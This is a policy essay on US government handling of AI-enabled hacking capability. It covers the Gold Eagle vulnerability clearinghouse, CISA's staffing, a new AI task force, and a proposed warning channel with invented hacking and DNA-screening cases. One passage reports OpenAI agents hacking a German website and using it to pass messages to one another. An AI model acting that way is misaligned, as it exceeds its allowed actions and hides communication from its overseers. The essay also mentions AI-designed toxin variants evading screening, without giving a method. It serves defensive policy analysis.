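The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline. Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, an online platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and rank the reports and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure. Officials said at the launch that a team of government and industry engineers would help rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. They were still building a system for sharing the flaws without leaks.

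Gold Eagle coordinates companies' work on vulnerabilities but cannot order them to make repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The article reports that at launch the administration had not said which agency would run the program day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration named no participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. Gold Eagle relies on the liability protections of the 2015 information-sharing Act, which Congress has since extended only to 11 December. A senior official said that without a renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

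The White House (2026) said on launch day that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. A month later, CISA described it more narrowly, as software that takes in reports produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) likewise covered it as a tool that CISA and the Treasury had released. Cybersecurity Dive's review that month found the program's value still unclear and cited no patch that Gold Eagle had distributed. There appears to be no public record of one since, though a software maker might fix a flaw after a Gold Eagle report without disclosing the source.

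The PHP flaws would have been a good test of Gold Eagle, which was supposed to concentrate on open-source software such as PHP, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Calif supplied its proof of the PHP2Shell flaw four weeks after the launch, yet the clearinghouse is not among the known members of the group that handled the flaw. Government staff may have helped in private. If they did not, finders with direct contacts had no need for a central body. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard predicted this in August, saying that people would go to Gold Eagle only when they knew that a flaw needed national coordination.

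Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could have "real value" if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. But she said that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts and that reports might wait for weeks or months. If 100 reports arrived each day and analysts could check only 50, 1,500 would be waiting after 30 days, and a new report would wait another 30 days. If software could discard half of the arrivals as duplicates, no backlog would form. Gold Eagle's narrower job could therefore be useful even if it never distributes a patch.

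Other specialists doubted that checking reports was the main difficulty. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance time needed to install fixes. He noted that the KEV list already had more than 1,600 entries and that federal agencies were missing its deadlines. Lorenc thought checking had become less of a problem because AI tools had made it much easier to separate real flaws from nonsense.

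The idea with the most support among Cybersecurity Dive's sources was for the government to tell people which patches matter and what to do if they cannot install one. The government knows more than most companies about what foreign spies and criminals are trying to attack. It could also publicize fixes that users make for software its developers no longer support. In October, such help would have been useful to people running old PHP versions, because the only official fixes for them were pieces of source code.

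Moussouris also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand separate projects to find them. Her firm, Luta Security, notes that the keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months. The firm used the case to illustrate poor procedures for handling reports, but it also gives companies a reason not to share sensitive information. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise reported that the system's success would depend on whether industry trusts it enough to share.

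Some critics opposed any government clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said that the private sector was "doing a great job" and that Congress had already assigned CISA to raise awareness. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run body encourages groupthink and lets officials see more of companies' algorithms. It prefers decentralized disclosure and calls Project Glasswing a success. But by early June, maintainers had fixed only about 6% of the flaws reported to them under Glasswing, so decentralized disclosure had not solved the repair problem either. Lorenc and Stamos both work for companies that sell software code security, and Lorenc's company runs its own coordination program, Athena. Their expertise is relevant, but a successful public program might compete with their products.

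### A smaller CISA and a new task force

Former officials told Axios that earlier administrations would have expected CISA to advise the White House on most of this. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer. It did not get access to Mythos Preview at first, although other agencies did. Nick Andersen, its acting director, joined the early calls with industry but had little influence on the process, according to one of Axios' sources. Another source said companies no longer knew who at the agency should receive threat information.

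Axios attributes the cuts to Trump's frustration with Chris Krebs, a former CISA director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The budget proposed for the following year would have removed up to 766 more positions, which Axios calls another quarter of the staff. CISA later told employees it planned to hire more than 300 people. If 766 is a quarter, the full staff is about 3,060, and the third who left were about 1,000. The new hires would then replace at most around three in ten of the people who left, and fewer if the 3,060 already excludes them.

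The agency could still act quickly, and it issued new repair deadlines for federal agencies within eight days of the order. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) treated the work as a test of whether a depleted agency could produce effective programs, and advised companies to assess frontier models for themselves. Writing a directive takes far fewer people than answering calls from thousands of utilities, so the directive's speed is weak evidence of whether the agency can run such programs. Axios also reports that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, and the audits of its automated sharing service partly support them.

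In October Trump gave the coordinating role to a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that CISA was not included. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement followed a meeting at which technology executives, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls. Trump called the commitment "self-policing and morally binding".

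The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and others. It will first produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibilities, due within 120 days, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027, 300 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Trump did not give the group an explicit duty to warn anyone. CISA still had some role in warnings, joining the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office in their December statement on cryptography.

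### The government and the April experts compared

| | April briefing | Five Eyes statement | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days after Mythos Preview | 5 | 76 | 98 |
| What it offers | 11 actions with start times | 5 general steps | Ranked reports of individual flaws |
| Main audience | Security chiefs | Business leaders | Software makers and operators |
| Power to compel | None | None | None |
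| Known measure of results | None | None | None |

The Five Eyes statement came 71 days after the briefing, which had forecast that downloadable models would match Mythos Preview within six months to a year. A company that waited for the governments' advice before acting had used up about two fifths of the shorter period. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because five agencies had to agree on a text.

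Governments warned late, but they could have made up for it by giving defenders new information. Several American agencies had early access to Mythos Preview, while most of the briefing's 60 contributors presumably did not. Yet the Five Eyes statement, as Muncaster describes it, contains no test results and no estimate of how likely an attack is. The April briefing had a flawed statistic, but it gave security chiefs a number and a schedule to take to their boards. The official advice was easier for small organizations to follow, but the briefing was more useful to large companies.

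The comparison is weakest on reach because neither the experts nor the agencies appear to have published how many organizations read their advice. The security chiefs who reviewed the briefing volunteered to do it over a weekend, so they are not typical readers. The official statement from five countries probably reached more executives, especially outside the technology industry. It may also have reached many people who had already seen the briefing, and the statement adds little for those who had acted on the briefing's advice.

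Governments used compulsion in June, but only on federal agencies and Anthropic. Their advice to a water company or a private hospital had no more legal force than the volunteers' advice. It may have carried more weight with insurers or regulators, but no evidence is available.

Nobody set up a way to learn whether any of these warnings worked. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline for Gold Eagle in August, "or nobody will ever know if this helped", and there is no sign that the Treasury did so. A baseline would need to include the number of reports received, the share that proved valid, and the time software makers took to fix the flaws. Even with such data, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the briefing, the order and the Five Eyes statement on private companies, because the three came so close together. CISA does collect data on repairs at federal agencies,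 so the government could most easily measure the response of the organizations it can command.

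## What a warning channel for AI capability jumps would need

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself when to announce that Mythos Preview could write exploits, whom to tell first and what to leave out. A warning channel for capability jumps would need rules set in advance for these decisions. Older channels have failed and succeeded often enough to show, at least roughly, what those rules should be.

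### When a laboratory should report

Laboratories need an agreed threshold at which they must report a test result. In 2001 the FBI's warning center had no agreed thresholds for judging how sophisticated an attack technique was, and the laws of 2026 mostly cover incidents. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the news came out in September. If nobody was injured, California's law would probably not have required a report. A federal draft from June defined critical safety incidents more broadly and did not require actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a model that does unusually well on a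 test has not had an incident.

The 2026 test results suggest requiring laboratories to report any tenfold gain in a model's score. This rule would have covered Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits on the same Firefox task where Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. If each gain were measured from the previous model, however, the rule would miss a slower climb. A series of models that each doubled the previous score would go from 2 to 256 in seven steps without triggering a report. Measuring each gain from the last result the laboratory reported would fix this. The fourth new model in the series, at 32, would then score 16 times that baseline and trigger a report. The rule also needs a minimum score, because any success after a score of zero would be an infinite gain.

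A second trigger should be based on defenders' plans, since what counts as a capability jump depends on what they have planned for. Federal agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws. If a model can turn a patch into a working exploit in less time than that, the deadline is too long to protect them, and the developer should report the result regardless of what its earlier models could do. Mythos Preview, which needed only hours, would have met this test too.

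Somebody outside the company should then repeat the test within days. PHP's developers could act on Calif's report because it came with an attack they could run themselves. VulnCheck, by contrast, still could not reconcile Anthropic's ledger of flaws after five months. The checker should choose its own test cases, since a developer may have unintentionally picked flattering ones. It should also publish who ran the test, so nobody mistakes one analysis for two, as officials could have with the Conficker group's research.

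All this takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, can keep up with releases. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. If each released a major model every three months and each check took one team five working days, the team would be busy for 100 working days a year. One team could manage that load unless two laboratories reported in the same week.

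### Who hears first, and what everyone else hears

The first warning should go to organizations whose decisions protect many others, such as software makers, large internet providers and national CERTs. Being large or paying dues should not be enough for a company to receive it. The warning should include a date for making it public, because secrecy rarely lasts as long as planned, as the leaks of the DNS and PHP flaws showed. With a fixed date, members don't have to argue for publication and can't keep postponing it.

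The second message is for everyone else. Unlike the color-coded terrorism alerts, it has to give people something to do, and a small hospital with no security staff has to be able to do it. Many local governments are also short of security staff. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that a significant share have fewer than five dedicated security employees.

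A useful public message would give a hospital at least one step that its computer contractor can finish in a day, and a deadline for that step. It would estimate the probability of attack so that the hospital can compare the risk with the cost of acting. It would also expire, as the alerts that replaced the U.S. color-coded terrorism threat levels did, so that the hospital knows when it can stop responding.

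The people running the channel also need to know whom to contact before anything happens. In the notification experiments many messages never arrived, and CISA's ransomware warnings depended heavily on one man's contacts. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' concern that the Super Intelligence Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators because it leaves out CISA. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for AI companies, which would help at the companies' end of the channel.

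A drill twice a year would show which addresses still work. If 6,000 of 10,000 hospitals replied, the channel's reach would be at least 60%.

### Protection, money and the power to give orders

Legal protection should cover the laboratory that reports an ability, the company that passes the report on, and the employee who takes it to an outside evaluator. The 2015 Act may not cover any of them, because it protects technical details of attacks. On 12 November the White House task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes no new rule or protection. Even with this protection, a company that reports a dangerous ability in a model should still answer for any harm the model later causes.

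People who sell a remedy often know the most about the problem, so excluding them would leave few experts. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if it is disclosed, and the April briefing would have been stronger if each recommendation had named the contributors who sold the relevant product. Somebody with nothing to sell should rate the severity of each warning. Companies that receive the restricted message should also agree not to use it to give their own customers a head start, as Chainguard did with the PHP patch.

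The KEV list shows why a channel should connect to somebody who can set deadlines. Federal agencies, which must follow it, repaired listed flaws on time more often than organizations that CISA could only advise. CISA cannot set deadlines for a private hospital, so the public message would still be only advice.

A warning channel needs funding that continues after the emergency ends. The Multi-State ISAC lost most of its members when federal money ran out, and the Conficker group exhausted its volunteers because it lacked the two to five paid staff it needed.

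The last requirement is a public record of hits, false alarms and misses, meaning harms that came without a warning. To make this possible, each warning has to include a claim that can turn out to be wrong, such as a 30% probability that attackers will use AI-built exploits against a certain kind of device within 90 days. Learning from this record would be slow. Even if the 30% estimates were right, there would be a 17% chance that none of the first five warnings came true. That chance would fall below 0.1% after 20 warnings, so it would take more than three years to show convincingly that a channel issuing six a year exaggerates. The record should include repairs as well as attacks, because a warning that led to repairs and prevented an attack can look like a false alarm.

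### What governments and researchers have proposed

The most detailed design, from June 2024, adapts the coordinated disclosure of software flaws to dual-use capabilities. These are abilities that would make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, allow powerful automated hacking, or let a model evade human control by deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal said that existing definitions of such abilities were too vague.

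The design divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders may be developers, hired evaluators such as METR, independent researchers or government testers. When they discover a new AI capability, they report it to the coordinator, preferably an office of the US government, which sorts the reports and sends the important ones to defenders. Defenders meet in a working group for each kind of risk, with CISA tentatively leading on hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons. Congress would require the developers of the most powerful models to report. Everyone else could report voluntarily, with protection for whistleblowers.

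Each report would name the model and give its test results, the safeguards in place and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors or thieves could use. The coordinator would also withhold any trade secrets in the reports from the public and other companies.

The researchers estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The lower part of that range is plausible for developers' own reports, since ten companies testing every quarter for six kinds of risk would produce 240. But independent finders could easily overwhelm the office with invalid reports, like those that slowed PHP's security team. The proposal would therefore give trusted finders an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

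The design is weakest on what should trigger a report. It leaves NIST or a similar body to set the thresholds, modeled on a system that sorts software flaws by how urgently someone must act. It also sets no reporting deadline, though it cites rules that give companies 72 hours and federal agencies one hour to report a cyber incident. The design built on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so Congress would now have to create that duty.

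The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that there was no timetable. He hoped to get the center right so that companies would not set up a parallel group. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the balance between government and industry leadership was still undecided. The center does not appear to have launched since.

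The playbook that CISA published in January 2025 tells the agency's partners how to voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, what protections apply, and what the agency will do with the information. A company whose chatbot leaks customer records would know whom to call, but the playbook has no procedure for a laboratory whose model has become surprisingly good at hacking.

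Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would impose legal requirements on AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. These two bills would rely on independent organizations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use.

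FRONTIER has changed since July, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was its lead sponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and duties that grew with the developer's size. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reporting, according to Policy Gradients. The November revision instead makes federal law a minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). A separate bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

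In the table, a dash means that public descriptions of the proposal contain nothing on the point.

| Requirement | 2024 disclosure proposal | AI-ISAC | 2025 playbook | Three bills of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed trigger | Left to a standards body | – | Incidents and flaws only | Regulator would set up the tests |
| Independent check within days | Government testers, no deadline | – | – | Government or outside testers |
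| Restricted and public messages | Restricted only | Sharing across sectors | Restricted | – |
| Steps for a small hospital | – | – | – | – |
| Known contacts | A working group for each risk | Members | CISA's partners | Developers and the regulator |
| Legal protection | For companies and whistleblowers | – | Explains existing protections | – |
| Limits on commercial interest | Government coordinator | Undecided | CISA receives the reports | Testers from outside the developer |
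| Power to give orders | Over reporting | None | None | Over models |
| Steady funding | About $8 million a year | – | – | – |
| Public record of results | – | – | – | – |

Most of the detail concerns the laboratory's end of the channel. The bills would give officials much more power over developers, but blocking an American model does not prepare a hospital for a similar one that somebody else releases. Hashim and colleagues also note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. According to the April briefing, downloadable models would probably match Mythos Preview within 12 months. The White House task force may move sooner, since it has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

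### An invented case: hacking

Suppose on a Monday a laboratory tests an unfinished model on 20 recent patches for remote-access gateways, the devices that let staff log in to an employer's network from home. The model builds working attacks from 18 of them in under an hour each. The last model the laboratory reported on managed one.

The laboratory repeats the test overnight to make sure the model had not seen the answers in training. On Tuesday it reports the result to the coordinator. On Wednesday the government's testers get access and choose 20 patches of their own. By Thursday evening the model has succeeded with 11 of them. The ability is real but weaker than the laboratory thought, and the coordinator uses the lower figure.

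On Friday, day 4, the coordinator sends the restricted message to the gateways' makers, the largest internet providers and the national CERTs, and sets day 14 as the end date. The makers have no single flaw to repair, but they can turn on automatic updates by default and publish fewer technical details with each patch. CISA begins drafting an order that gives federal agencies one day to patch these devices. The coordinator also confidentially asks the other laboratories whether their models can do the same.

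On day 7 a second laboratory says its model can also attack a gateway within an hour of a patch. There is now less reason to keep quiet, so the coordinator brings the public message forward to day 8. In it, the coordinator tells hospitals that AI models have this ability and advises them to turn on automatic updates within two weeks or disconnect any gateway that cannot update itself. The coordinator also estimates a 20% chance that attackers will break into an unpatched gateway within 90 days.

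If a hospital would pay its contractor $1,000 for the change and would lose $200,000 in a break-in, it should act on any break-in probability above 0.5%. The answer would be the same even if the coordinator's estimate were ten times too high.

If a downloadable model with the same ability appears on day 60, hospitals will have had 52 days to make the change, and at the 30-day pace used earlier about 70% of them will have done so. If the coordinator had waited until day 45, the share would be 29%. Both figures are probably too high, because many hospitals would be slower than that and some would never read the message.

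The warning expires on day 98. The coordinator publishes the number of known attacks and a scan showing how many gateways still run old software, and adds the 20% estimate to the record.

### The same case in biology

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences. Suppose outside biologists testing a design tool for its developer find that the tool can alter a known toxin so much that the screening software no longer recognizes it. They report the finding to the coordinator the next day but leave the designs with the developer, because sending a copy would create another opportunity for theft.

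Checking is much harder here. A hacking test can run on an isolated computer, but making a toxin to prove that it works is dangerous and could be a crime. The checkers would therefore test the claim in two parts. By day 3 they can run the altered sequences through copies of the screening software, without making anything, to see whether it misses them. A secure government laboratory may need weeks to establish whether the altered toxin is still poisonous, so the coordinator has to work with a prediction until then.

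The channel should probably not wait. Closer screening would delay some researchers' orders by a few days, but it might prevent very large harm, so by the cost-loss rule even a small probability of that harm justifies it. On day 4 the restricted message goes to the DNA companies, the makers of the screening software, the health department and the developers of similar design tools, who are few enough to reach by phone. CISA has no role, and hospitals are left out because they could not act on the warning.

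No patch can end the danger. Better screening software would catch these designs, but a determined buyer could look for a supplier that does not screen orders. Treatments take far longer to develop than software updates. The restricted stage would last until the main suppliers had updated their software, which might take a month. The coordinator would never publish the toxin's name or the method of altering it.

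The public message on day 30 would therefore be short, saying that a design tool had been able to get past screening and that most suppliers had closed the gap. The one useful step for a hospital, which takes about an hour, would be to make sure its staff know how to report an unusual cluster of illnesses to the public health authorities. Internet scans could not show whether the warning had worked, but the coordinator could send each supplier harmless test orders and publish how many the suppliers caught.

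### Objections

A public warning reaches attackers as well as defenders. The 2024 proposal rests on the idea that defenders have time only while attackers either do not know about an ability or cannot get a model that has it. After a public warning, defenders can count only on attackers not having the model. In the hacking case, news about gateways would help an attacker who already had a comparable model and had not thought to aim it there, but there may be few such attackers. The case against publishing is much stronger in biology, where the idea itself could help someone, so it makes sense to withhold more for longer. Rival laboratories also learn from publication that something is possible, though a rival that is nearly there learns little.

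Critics could also say that defenders already hear too many alarms. Simmons and Sutter found more tornado deaths where false alarms were more common, and there is no obvious reason to expect security staff to tolerate false alarms any better. A channel that published all 240 reports estimated above would issue nearly five a week. It should publish perhaps six a year and accept that it will sometimes fail to warn when it should have. It cannot stop a company from announcing a frightening new model, but it could publish its own check of the claim, which would be especially useful when the result was less impressive than the announcement.

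Secrecy favors large firms, and no rule can fully prevent this. A cloud company that gets the restricted message will protect its own systems first. Small hospitals that rent software from that company benefit somewhat, but a hospital that runs an old server gains nothing until the public message comes. Keeping the restricted stage short limits the unfairness. Project Glasswing is harder to defend on these grounds because it gave selected companies access to the model itself and set no date for everyone else.

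Government control may deter laboratories from reporting. After Anthropic's models went offline for 19 days in June, any company could reasonably fear that a frank report would lead to the loss of a product. A legal duty to report would only partly solve this, because a laboratory might test less, and it cannot report an ability it never tested for. A lack of trust also kept most early ISACs from sending information to the FBI's warning center.

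This objection conflicts with the need for a link to somebody who can give orders. The three bills would put the tests and the power to block models under one department. It would be better to separate them, so that a report could quickly lead to an order that federal agencies patch their systems, while an order against the laboratory's own model would need separate evidence and a separate decision. Two ideas in the 2024 proposal would help. The coordinator could sit in a non-regulatory body, such as NIST or a private organization like CERT/CC, and agencies could sign contracts that limit how they use what they receive. Neither would reassure a company that expects the White House to ignore the arrangement.

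Finally, the ability may spread before any channel can act. In the 2024 proposal's example, a hostile country needs a year to match the laboratory's hacking model, and by then defenders have repaired the worst flaws. But in April 2026, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The open letter that more than 100 organizations signed in August described a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*).

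Laboratories could gain some time by also reporting, before they finish training a model, what they expect it to be able to do. Many of those forecasts would be wrong, so they belong in the restricted channel, where a mistake does less harm. But if several laboratories reach an ability in the same week and a downloadable model follows a day later, owners working at the 30-day pace will have dealt with about 2% of their systems. The channel could then help only the hospitals that had already acted on an earlier warning, for example by turning on automatic updates.
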